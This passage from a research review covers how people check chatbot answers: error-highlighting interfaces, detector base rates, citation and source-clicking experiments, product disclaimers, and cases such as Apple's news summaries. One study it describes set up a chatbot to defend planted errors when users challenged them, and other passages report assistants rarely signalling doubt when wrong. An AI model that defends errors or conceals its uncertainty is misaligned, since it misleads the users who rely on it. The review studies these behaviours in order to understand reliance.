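| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for the whole task | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on items without an error (out of five) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
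| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The differences in time and wasted checks were significant, but the difference in correct judgements was not. With U-Lens, nearly every check went to a real error, yet participants failed to judge more than a quarter of the items correctly, so a good mark can lead someone to an error they cannot confirm.

Both interfaces used the same method to score sentences, so the improvement probably came from the finer marks, the ranking and the explanations. The experiment cannot show which of these mattered most. It also cannot show how much U-Lens improves on plain text, because everyone saw marks of some kind. The researchers also excluded answers with almost no errors, where a list of doubtful passages would direct people to more passages that are true.

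### Why better models need better detectors

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose that it catches 80% of false phrases and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If b is the share of phrases that are false, the share of flags that are right is:

0.8b / (0.8b + 0.1(1 − b))

The table applies this detector to 1,000 phrases from three models of different quality.

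| | 430 false phrases | 50 false phrases | 10 false phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| False phrases flagged | 344 | 40 | 8 |
| True phrases flagged | 57 | 95 | 99 |
| All flags | 401 | 135 | 107 |
| Share of flags that are right | 86% | 30% | 7% |
| False phrases left unflagged | 86 | 10 | 2 |
| Share of unflagged phrases that are false | 14% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

With 430 false phrases, a reader can almost assume that a flagged phrase is false. With 50, about two flags in three are false alarms, and with ten, more than nine in ten are. The same detector produces a larger share of false alarms on a better model because there are fewer errors to find and more true phrases to flag by mistake. For 30% of its flags to be right with only ten false phrases, it would have to flag about 2% of true phrases instead of 10%.

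Most experiments on marking use text with an error rate close to that in the left-hand column. About half of the Beyoncé answer was wrong, as were 43% of the facts in *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), an experiment on removing doubtful text. OpenAI reported in 2025 that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, which is close to the middle column. People may therefore respond less well to marks in a product than in an experiment, because they would soon learn that most of the product's marks are on correct text.

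The flags would still save some effort. With ten false phrases, a reader who checks flagged phrases finds one error for every 13 checks, compared with one for every 100 when checking at random. Checking the flagged phrases may be worthwhile for a legal brief, but hardly for a holiday plan. Designers can flag only the most doubtful phrases, which reduces false alarms but leaves more errors unmarked.

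The example's assumption that the detector still catches 80% of errors is optimistic. If a better model repeats most of its remaining errors, a detector that looks for disagreement between answers will miss more of them.

### What an unmarked passage tells the reader

A passage is left unmarked when the detector does not find enough reason to doubt it, but readers may take the missing mark to mean that the passage is true. In the table, unmarked phrases are false less often than phrases in the text as a whole, but with the weakest model one in seven unmarked phrases is still false.

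Some U-Lens users were aware of this risk and still checked unmarked text less. One admitted not reading it very carefully. Another said that if an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". A third, when not in a hurry, did extra work to see whether U-Lens had missed anything important. These comments show that marks can draw attention away from the rest of an answer, but not how often this causes people to miss errors. Participants' five checks could not show that either, because the results would not include an error they never checked.

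In the coding study, even a perfectly placed mark could give a false sense of completeness. Deleting the marked "0" made the program pass every automatic test, but it still failed in one case the tests did not cover.

Marks that indicate support are riskier than marks that indicate doubt. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts from the question that their answers relied on. The highlights helped people with limited time recognise right answers more quickly and accurately, but also tended to make them believe wrong ones. A model can highlight an accurate fact and still draw a false conclusion from it.

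This is a reason to be careful with green, even though people like answers in which every phrase has a colour. Marking a false phrase green discourages a check the reader needed, which is worse than prompting an unnecessary check by marking a true phrase red. In the car experiment, red alone worked almost as well as red and green together. An interface that uses only red should still include a note that the unmarked text has not been confirmed, and should show which passages were checked and which could not be.

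### Hiding doubtful text

Do and Geyer tested whether it is better to hide doubtful text. They asked 148 IBM employees to imagine being journalists and to read four ChatGPT biographies of people they did not know. Human annotators had already labelled each claim as right or wrong, so the experiment shows what would happen with a nearly perfect error detector.

One group read the original text. A second saw the wrong facts in orange, and a third saw the right facts in blue. For a fourth group, the researchers replaced the wrong facts with "[..]". For a fifth, they made the wrong facts vaguer, so that "moving to Paris in 1950", for example, might become "moving to another country in the 1950s". After each biography, participants judged whether one statement about the person was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

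| | Plain text | Wrong facts in orange | Right facts in blue | Wrong facts removed | Wrong facts made vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (1–5) | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Rated correctness of the text (1–5) | 3.15 | 2.78 | 3.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Rated completeness of the text (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.39 | 3.61 | 3.07 | 3.43 |
| Statements judged correctly | 78% | 66% | 78% | 86% | 90% |
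| Opened the Wikipedia page | 58% | 37% | 60% | 59% | 56% |

Removing wrong facts or making them vague produced significantly more trust than the other three versions. It also led to significantly more correct judgements than orange marks did, but not significantly more than plain text did. Do and Geyer still conclude that this approach calibrated trust better than plain text. The number of people who opened Wikipedia did not differ significantly between versions, so there is no evidence that orange marks encouraged checking. If anything, fewer people opened it when they saw the marks.

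The task also gave hiding an advantage. Participants judged statements from the original biographies. After the researchers had removed or blurred the wrong facts, a false statement no longer matched anything in the text, so people could reject it just because they couldn't find it. Users of a real product would not have to judge claims that the system had already deleted.

The extra trust was deserved in this experiment, because the remaining text was accurate. An ordinary detector would leave some errors in the text unmarked and would also delete true statements. In the example with 50 false phrases, hiding everything flagged would remove 40 false phrases and 95 true ones. With ten false phrases, it would remove 8 false and 99 true.

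The main objection to hiding doubtful passages is that readers cannot check them. Someone who sees a phrase in orange can look it up and keep it if it is true, but they cannot do this when the phrase is replaced with "[..]". Participants did not rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete, but they knew almost nothing about the people described and could hardly tell what was missing. Deletion can also make the remaining text misleading. If a detector removed the second half of "Take two tablets a day, unless you have kidney disease", the remaining advice would be dangerous for some readers.

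Vague wording keeps more of the sentence, but how vague it needs to be depends on how wrong the original was. Changing "in 1950" to "in the 1950s" corrects the sentence if the move was in 1954, but not if it was in 1962. A detector that only estimates whether a claim is false does not measure how far off it is. The researchers corrected the vague versions by hand, which a chatbot company could not do for every answer.

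In defence of hiding doubtful passages, Do and Geyer cite the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers do not say what they believe to be false. They also report that some programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study wondered why an AI would highlight its own mistakes instead of leaving them out. This is a good argument for removing claims that are almost certainly wrong, but a much weaker one for removing a claim with a 30% chance of being wrong, which is what a flag means in the middle column of the detector table.

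Do and Geyer do not recommend hiding doubtful text for every use. They exclude high-stakes decisions that require human oversight, and a programmer may need to see doubtful code to repair it. As a compromise, Do and Geyer suggest letting readers reveal hidden text by moving the pointer over the gap, though they did not test this. Readers could then recover true statements, but only if they suspected the gap hid something worth seeing.

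## Experiments on sources and checking

Marking a doubtful phrase shows readers what to check, but they still have to find a source to check it against. A citation gives them one, and many users say they want citations. Citations make checking easier, because opening a link takes less effort than starting a search, so readers may check more often. But a citation can also make an answer look as if someone has already checked it, so readers may see less need to open the link.

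| | If citations make checking cheaper | If citations make answers look checked |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the answer differently | Mainly people who open a source | Also people who open nothing |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Falls | Rises |
| Effect of irrelevant citations | No benefit | More trust, until someone looks at them |
| Time spent on an answer | Longer | No longer |

Both effects can occur at once, so an experiment that measures only average trust cannot separate them.

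### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they each used ChatGPT to answer three questions, such as whether collecting rainwater is illegal in Colorado. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of 48 cases, and participants agreed with 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they agreed with nine of those. Their confidence was about as high when they agreed with a wrong reply (6.15 out of 7) as when they agreed with a right one (5.97).

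Participants then retried the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources or a challenge to the answer. They got a different result in only three of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. Checking sources was more useful. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly despite a wrong reply 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. On a question about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant noticed only after reading the sources.

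The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment, meaning they had published their plan before collecting data. Each of 308 US adults answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web. The last two rows below, which are not from the paper, show how many correct decisions the results imply if Theta is right 50% or 90% of the time.

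| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| How well Theta justified wrong answers (1–7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| Would ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer | 65% | 28% | 47% | 26% |
| Correct decisions, half of answers right | 45% | 48% | 53% | 52% |
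| Correct decisions, 90% of answers right | 63% | 72% | 69% | 74% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and seemed to increase agreement with right ones, though that increase was not significant on its own. The difference between the effects of sources on right and wrong answers was significant (p = 0.002).

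The best design depends on how accurate the system is. At these rates, sources alone lead to more correct decisions than an explanation alone only if the system is right less than about 75% of the time. When it is right more than about 57% of the time, people do best with both sources and an explanation. These thresholds are rough, because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. Participants found Theta's wrong answers more convincing than its right ones even when it gave no reasons.

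Participants rated a wrong answer as better justified when it had links under it, and 29 wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it gave no sources. But another 45 wrote that they had disagreed because the sources contradicted its answer, which they could know only by reading them.

Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people decided correctly 19.5% of the time if it gave no sources, 24.2% if it gave sources but they opened none, and still only 37.0% if they opened at least one. People opened a source in only a quarter of the decisions where Theta gave them, but those decisions accounted for a little over half of the improvement. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful people anyway. Across right and wrong answers, people spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked and 1.1 when they did not.

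The links were unusually helpful for checking Theta's answers. The researchers wrote the answers with ChatGPT but took the links from Perplexity, and found them all real and relevant. A wrong answer could therefore appear above pages that contradicted it. A chatbot that writes its answer from the pages it cites may instead repeat their errors, and a user who opened the links would then find the same errors there.

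Contradictions within an answer also reduced reliance. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People still agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% of the consistent ones. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

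### Citations that few people inspect

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let people ask whatever they liked, which is closer to ordinary use. In March 2024, 303 participants each asked ChatGPT ten questions through a website and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to web pages related to the answer, while others got citations to pages chosen at random from those found for other people's questions.

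People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations increased trust no more than one did. Random citations were less convincing than relevant ones, but Ding and colleagues report that even they increased trust, which fits the idea that citations make an answer look checked. The increase disappeared when people inspected the random citations. Answers with inspected random citations scored 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance.

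To inspect a citation, people only had to rest the mouse on its number, which displayed the web address. They did this for 10% of the answers that had citations. They trusted those answers less, perhaps because doubt had led them to look or because the address itself looked wrong. The researchers had searched for even the relevant pages after ChatGPT wrote the answer, so the answer did not come from them. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the appearance of support, but it did not test whether people accepted fewer errors. In Warren and colleagues' screenshot experiment, where nobody could open the sources, source icons barely affected people's first impressions.

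### When people can search the web

A chatbot's errors might matter less if a search engine is one click away. *The Decision to Verify* tested this with 199 people who answered six multiple-choice questions. Each page showed a chatbot's answer with working links, along with a button that opened a Google search. The chatbot was wrong half the time. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited, so the researchers did not have to rely on self-reports.

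Checking depended mostly on the person. Not counting other AI tools, 82 participants visited websites for all six questions, and 63 visited none for any question. People were not detectably more or less likely to visit these websites when the chatbot was wrong (p = 0.92). They visited them more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but this suspicion also made them reject right answers.

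Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites. The researchers measured trust after the task, so some participants may have reported low trust because their checks had turned up errors. The paper, however, treats trust as an attitude people brought with them.

More surprisingly, people who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. Those who consulted other AI tools did better, and the paper suggests this as a way to check, but its further analysis weakens that advice. People who generally used more AI tools were more accurate than others, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used more tools. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of person who uses several tools rather than from checking with them.

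Participants probably failed to benefit from searching partly because the researchers had looked for questions on which sources conflict. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot answered 2000, the year Estonia gave internet access a legal basis, but the researchers counted 2009, the year France recognised the right, as correct. A quick search could turn up support for either date, and participants often treated one matching source as enough.

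### How often people open sources

The studies counted different actions, but in all of them a substantial share of people checked nothing.

| Study | What counted as checking | How often | People who never did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, thinking aloud | Checking a source | 64% of cases with sources | |
| Kim and colleagues, experiment | Clicking a link | 26% of answers with sources | 61% |
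| Ding and colleagues | Resting the mouse on a citation | 10% of answers with citations | 58% |
| *The Decision to Verify* | Visiting any non-AI website | About 55% of questions | 32% |
| Degachi and colleagues, below | Clicking a link | | 67% |

Checking was most common when a researcher was watching on a video call. The high rate in *The Decision to Verify* includes people's own searches, and the chatbot's links made up only 1% of the ordinary pages they visited. Most participants dropped out of that study when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who remained may not be typical.

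None of these figures measures how often people open sources in daily life. The nearest evidence comes from self-reports in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026). In the study, 57 people read a simulated chat about coffee and heart health. One of the chatbot's three replies contained an error, and every reply had two links to accurate pages. Participants then described how they had used links in earlier AI searches. The researchers coded 13 answers as "never" and 16 as having used links before but not in this task.

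Some participants said they wanted information in one place and would use Google if they wanted to visit another page. Others opened links only to explore a subject in more depth. One participant was satisfied because the chatbot "also pasted source links", although this participant had not checked them.

The study mainly tested whether the chatbot's manner affects whether people click its source links. One version used technical language and statistics, and the other was friendly and informal, with humour and emojis. People loaded source pages more often with the friendly version, but the number of different links they clicked did not differ significantly. The friendly version also did not change how often people agreed with the chatbot, how accurate they were or how much they trusted it.

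The effect on page loads is also doubtful. Four participants loaded source pages more than 20 times each, while most loaded none. The statistical method assumes that counts vary much less than this, so it can make a chance difference look significant. The results also varied with health literacy, the ability to find and use health information. People with low health literacy clicked more with the technical version, perhaps because they found it harder to understand. Degachi and colleagues' evidence on why people don't open links is stronger than their evidence on how to get them to do so.

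### Why chatbots discourage checking

Nielsen Norman Group attributes the lack of checking to efficiency, not laziness. People use chatbots to save time, so they skip checks that seem out of proportion to the risk of error. To check an answer fully, the reader has to pick out the claims that matter, open each source, find the relevant passage, judge whether the source is reliable and decide whether the conclusion follows. If the reader prompts the chatbot again to correct an error, they have to check the new answer too, because it may contain new mistakes.

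The group also blames the interface. Good grammar and neat formatting make a first draft look finished, and some people do not read it to the end. Some cover letters the group received from internship applicants still ended with a chatbot's offer of further help. Many chatbots also suggest a new question after each answer, which leads the user to move on.

The group would replace some of these suggestions with questions about sources or certainty. This idea needs testing before it is adopted, because follow-up prompts in the think-aloud study raised people's confidence more often than they corrected their answers. A more promising proposal is to link directly to the passage that supports a claim, or to preview that passage beside the answer. Users would then not have to search a long page, and some of the young people Warren and colleagues interviewed liked such excerpts.

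### Careful and careless users

Opening a link is only one sign that someone is using a chatbot carefully. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers, including 11 in the summary and 20 in the travel advice, and had instructed it to defend the errors when users challenged them.

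For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that ended up in the finished work. For the ranking, they compared each person's results with and without the chatbot. Software then grouped similar stretches of behaviour, each lasting 10 to 60 seconds, and the researchers looked for groups with unusually high or low overreliance.

| Behaviour | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
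|---|---|---|
| Starting the summary or trip | | Read the task before turning to the chatbot |
| Copying travel advice | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often whole paragraphs, unedited | One to three, sometimes followed by edits |
| Ranking the items | Returned to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer, then did the ranking alone |
| Editing the summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted a long passage | Changed particular words and phrases |
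| Having doubts about the ranking | Paused, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its answer | |

The last pattern is the most troubling because these users were sceptical. They asked sensible questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", but put them to the chatbot that had made the error. One participant explained why they disagreed, but then said "it convinced me". A warning that only raises doubt would not have helped these users, who needed another source.

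The patterns do not prove that careless habits caused the errors. Anyone who pastes a whole answer also pastes its mistakes, so part of the connection comes from how the habits were measured. Participants had only 15 minutes for each task, and the researchers warned them that their pay might fall if they did not use the chatbot and take the work seriously. The pattern of doubt followed by acceptance came from only nine people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to predict who will rely too much on the chatbot.

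They nevertheless suggest that products respond to such behaviour. When someone repeatedly pastes from a chatbot, for example, the software could highlight names and numbers in the pasted text and look for sources that confirm them. This would interrupt people less often than a warning on every answer, and would do so just as they are about to use the text. The researchers did not test this idea, and such a feature would also interrupt people who had already checked the text elsewhere.

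### When the source itself fails

The experiments that measured reliance gave people real, working links, which products do not always provide. While preparing *The Decision to Verify*, the researchers found that GPT-4.1 sometimes gave broken links, even with web search on. They generated new answers until every link worked, so participants never encountered this problem.

A working link to the wrong page is harder to notice than a dead link. ChatGPT misattributed most of the quotations it was asked to trace in the Columbia Journalism Review's test, but that test does not show how often the citations in ordinary answers fail. According to Blanchard and colleagues, a public database had catalogued 1,434 legal cases involving hallucinated material by May 2026. The database does not count filings in which AI made no such errors, so it gives no error rate, but it does show that invented material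 still reaches courts even though lawyers have a professional duty to check.

*Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) presents a method for improving citations but warns that a correctly cited passage may be false, or misleading without its context. Google's advice to eat rocks, for example, came from a real source whose claim was false. A link to the exact passage would only have made that claim easier to find.

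A reader catches an error through a citation only if three things happen. They have to open the source, the source has to contradict the answer or fail to support it, and they have to notice. The share of wrong answers caught is therefore:

share opened × share of those sources that expose the error × share of exposed errors noticed

Suppose that people open sources for 25% of wrong answers, that 80% of those sources expose the error, and that people notice it half the time. They would then catch 10% of the wrong answers. Doubling the clicks would raise this to 20% only if the additional readers were as attentive as the first. If half of the sources repeated the error instead of exposing it, the original 10% would fall to about 6%, and a company that counts only clicks would miss the decline.

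### Everyday questions

Laboratory tasks need known answers so that researchers can score them. Most of the questions above had one correct option, and participants knew they had to find it. Someone who asks a chatbot how to word a complaint or whether to change jobs may get a mix of facts, guesses and advice, and no single page can confirm all of it. Researchers also chose unusually difficult questions and made the chatbot wrong far more often than current models are on ordinary questions. People who rarely see errors have less reason to check, so they may open even fewer sources than the participants did.

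Most of the experiments also gave participants the question, which removes another cause of error. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial in which 1,298 people used language models for help with ten medical scenarios. On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the models identified them in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual resources. The gap arose at least partly in the conversation between person and model. Checking the final answer against a source would not necessarily have closed it, because an accurate page about the wrong illness can support every sentence of an answer that does not apply to the reader.

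Field studies could fill some of these gaps. A company could show passage previews to a random half of its users for several weeks and record who opened the sources. It would also need to check a sample of the answers for errors and ask the users who received them what they did next, because its logs would not show whether someone who opened a source noticed an error or acted on the answer anyway.

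## What products have told their users

Outside researchers' experiments, companies choose what users see, and their notices, terms and advertising often give different impressions of how far to rely on a chatbot. Dated pages and audits show how these messages have changed since 2022, but they seldom show why.

### The standing notice

Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) quotes OpenAI's early statement that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". ChatGPT's opening screen was vaguer. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users*, it listed three limitations, including that ChatGPT may "occasionally" generate incorrect content. OpenAI had meanwhile published a 60-page document on the model's risks, which few users would read.

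By May 2023 every page of ChatGPT had a notice, which *ChatGPT should include inline tips* (Willison, 2023) quotes in full. The other companies also put a one-line notice near the chat box.

| Period | Product | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, later Copilot | "surprises and mistakes are possible" |
| Early 2023 | Google's Bard, later Gemini | may display "inaccurate or offensive information" |
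| May 2023 | ChatGPT | "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" |
| From 2024 | ChatGPT | "can make mistakes. Check important info." |
| From 2024 | Claude | "can make mistakes. Please double-check responses." |
| From 2025 | Gemini | "can make mistakes, so double-check it" |

The wording of the notices has become more similar. The newer ones no longer name any kind of error, but they give users an action to take. None of them conveys that the mistakes may be plausible, as OpenAI's first description did.

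People seem to prefer advice to check a chatbot's answers over a warning that it makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, conducted for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Asked to highlight helpful and unhelpful words in sample notices, respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes and responded more favourably to advice to check results and give feedback. Since 70% already believed that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, a reminder would have told most of them nothing new. But a notice that people like may not make them check more, and Google has a commercial interest in notices that don't discourage users.

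The wording of the notice has changed more than its location. In 2023, after a US lawyer submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented to a court, many people said the lawyer should have read the warning on the page. Willison thought the warning was inadequate and wanted tips to appear within the conversation.

Roselli (2025), in *Generic LLM Chatbot Attestation*, presented a prototype that puts the warning behind a link near the submit button. The link opens an explanation that differs for general users, programmers, accessibility specialists and lawyers. Lawyers and accessibility specialists must also tick a box before they can submit a question. Roselli doubted that people would read a notice attached to the submit button, because by then they want the answer. A notice shown only with the first question would also not reappear for someone who returned to the same session after lunch. The prototype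 adapts the warning to the user's work, but lawyers who tick the box every day could start doing so without reading the explanation.

### Terms and advertising

The companies' terms of service go much further than their notices. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) compares several of them. OpenAI's terms warn of output that "does not accurately reflect real people, places, or facts", and under Anthropic's terms, use of its services is "SOLELY AT YOUR OWN RISK". OpenAI's phrase is close to the wording of ChatGPT's 2023 notice, which fits Nielsen Norman Group's suspicion that such notices serve partly to limit liability. The resemblance doesn't show which text came first or who wrote it.

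Microsoft had the widest gap between its terms and its marketing. The Copilot terms that took effect in October 2025 say "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and tell users not to rely on it for important advice (Microsoft, 2025). The same document also asks users to check Copilot's information before they make decisions or act, though users who didn't rely on it for important advice would have little need to.

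When users noticed the entertainment clause in Copilot's terms in spring 2026, a Microsoft spokesperson called it "legacy language" from Copilot's beginnings in Bing and promised to change it. ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* reports this reply but also quotes the 2023 terms, which said the services were "for entertainment purposes", without the word "only". Microsoft therefore made the phrase stricter when it rewrote the terms in 2025. Microsoft's (2026) summary of changes to the broader Microsoft Services Agreement mentions a renamed Copilot section but not the entertainment clause, which is in a separate document.

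Some critics confused two products. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) contrasts the clause with Microsoft's promotion of Copilot as an indispensable co-worker. But $30 a month is the price of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, which the consumer terms don't cover unless that version states otherwise. The contrast is still fair for the free product, which Microsoft calls "your personal AI companion" in those consumer terms.

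Health products show the same tension. *Health Care Without the Hospital*, an article by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes how subscribers can give Claude access to their lab results, health records and wearable data. OpenAI sells a similar service, ChatGPT Health. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclaim liability for the accuracy of health answers and say the products are not for diagnosis or treatment. But people who connect their blood tests to a chatbot probably want to know what the results mean for them, which is close to asking for a diagnosis.

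In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policy drew attention for barring people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional involved. ChatGPT continued to answer such questions. According to the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Karan Singhal of OpenAI replied that the rule was not new and that "Model behavior remains unchanged". The newsletter accuses OpenAI of shifting blame to users. Ochsner, in *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, quotes a law lecturer who thinks the policy could even help OpenAI countersue a user who accused it of malpractice. The same lecturer expects people without lawyers to keep using ChatGPT for their cases. The policy changes who bears the loss when they do, without changing the answers they see.

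### Medical disclaimers inside answers

A chatbot's answer can itself include a warning, such as a statement that the model is not a doctor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how common these warnings are by asking 17 language models 500 health questions, based on frequent web searches, three times each. They counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or that its answer can't replace professional advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count.

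| Year of the model | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The fall is large but less steady than it looks. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers, while the other eight models averaged about 1.3%, counting each model equally as in the averages for 2023 and 2025. Most developers' models had therefore nearly stopped adding disclaimers by 2024, a year earlier than the headline figure indicates.

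The researchers also collected all the answers between February and April 2025, so the table compares older models with newer ones but doesn't show what people saw in 2022. They used the companies' programming interfaces, which leave out any notice the website displays around the answer.

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers about medical images with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their figures for individual models imply a 2025 average of roughly 10%. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and about a quarter of those about mammograms and skin photographs, while the other three 2025 models added almost none. Even at 10%, disclaimers were much rarer than in 2023.

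Even the older disclaimers were often missing from answers where a mistake can be dangerous. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions.

Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, thinks companies may be using fewer disclaimers to win trust as they compete for users, because people who see no warning will worry less about hallucinations. Developers may instead have seen less need for disclaimers as models improved. Sharma and colleagues found that models that interpreted images more accurately did include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But accuracy rose and disclaimers fell over the same years, so the correlation would appear under either explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to tell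 MIT Technology Review whether they had reduced disclaimers on purpose.

Later work suggests that models now more often send people to a doctor than describe their own limits. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) tested four models on 227 real patient queries in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional. The advice was more urgent when the symptoms were. Three of the four models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3) were also in Sharma and colleagues' study, which found no disclaimers in Grok 3's answers. The two studies' results differ mostly because their definitions differ. The later study put disclaimers and referrals on one scale and recorded only the strongest element of each answer, so it can't show how many answers also mentioned the model's limits.

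Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, recorded referrals and disclaimers separately. They gave 41 models 19 descriptions of people with mental health problems or ordinary distress, each written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person concerned. Of 35,055 answers, 85% recommended a professional and 11% carried a disclaimer about AI or medical advice. The 85% may understate how often patients receive a referral, because a third of the prompts were written as if by a clinician, who has less need of a referral.

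A referral is arguably the better message because it gives the reader something to do and can vary with the symptoms. But it doesn't show which part of the answer might be wrong, and people who can't get an appointment still have only the answer to rely on.

### Whether assistants signal doubt when they are wrong

In the Columbia Journalism Review's 2024 test, ChatGPT signalled doubt in only about 5% of its wrong attributions. In a larger test in March 2025, the magazine gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. Over 60% of the answers were wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles and signalled doubt 15 times, so it flagged at most 11% of its errors. Microsoft's Copilot was unusual in declining more questions than it answered.

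*Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, a small medical test from 2026, found large differences between four chatbots. It compared 40 answers from each with expert consensus, then looked for overconfident wording in the answers that raised a safety concern.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a safety concern (of 40) | 6 | 8 | 17 | 25 |
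| Of these, overconfident wording | 2 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| Of these, failed to refer the patient for a needed examination | 2 | 5 | 16 | 15 |

Most of Gemini's unsafe answers sounded too sure. None of Copilot's did, but nearly all of them left out an examination the patient needed. Such an omission can make an answer dangerous even if every sentence in it is true and suitably cautious, and neither hedging nor marking doubtful words would reveal it. The count of overconfident answers used a loose standard, since one coder's judgement was enough to include an answer. It also covers only unsafe answers, so it can't show whether Gemini sounded less sure when it was right.

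### Apple's news summaries

In December 2024, an Apple feature that summarised phone notifications turned a BBC story into the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The summary appeared under the BBC's name. The BBC complained, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to withdraw the feature.

Apple first responded in early January 2025 by promising an update that would make clearer when a notification was an AI summary. Reporters Without Borders objected that this merely passed responsibility to users. More errors had come to light by then, and later that month Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps while it worked on improvements. It kept other summaries but put them in italics to distinguish them from ordinary notifications. Apple brought the news summaries back with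 iOS 26 in September 2025 as an option, with a warning that they might contain errors.

The label was a weak remedy for this kind of error. The summary was unfaithful to the article, so readers could discover the mistake only by opening the article, which a notification summary is meant to save them from doing. Italics would have shown that software wrote the sentence, but not that it was false. Roselli cites the withdrawal as support for warning chatbot users, but Apple's decision suggests that a company may consider a warning insufficient for some content.

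### Google's AI Overviews

Google had faced a similar problem in May 2024, when people shared AI Overviews that recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. Within days, Liz Reid, Google's head of search, blamed unusual queries, satirical pages and misread forum posts, and listed more than a dozen technical changes. Google would better detect nonsensical questions, limit satire and user-written content, and show fewer overviews where they had not proved helpful. Almost all the changes affected what the system retrieved and when it answered, not how the page warned readers.

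Google made a second round of changes after a January 2026 Guardian report on misleading overviews on medical subjects, including figures for normal liver tests that ignored differences between patients. Google removed the overviews for some of these searches, but slightly different wordings could still produce one. It would not comment on individual removals but said it makes broad improvements where overviews lack context.

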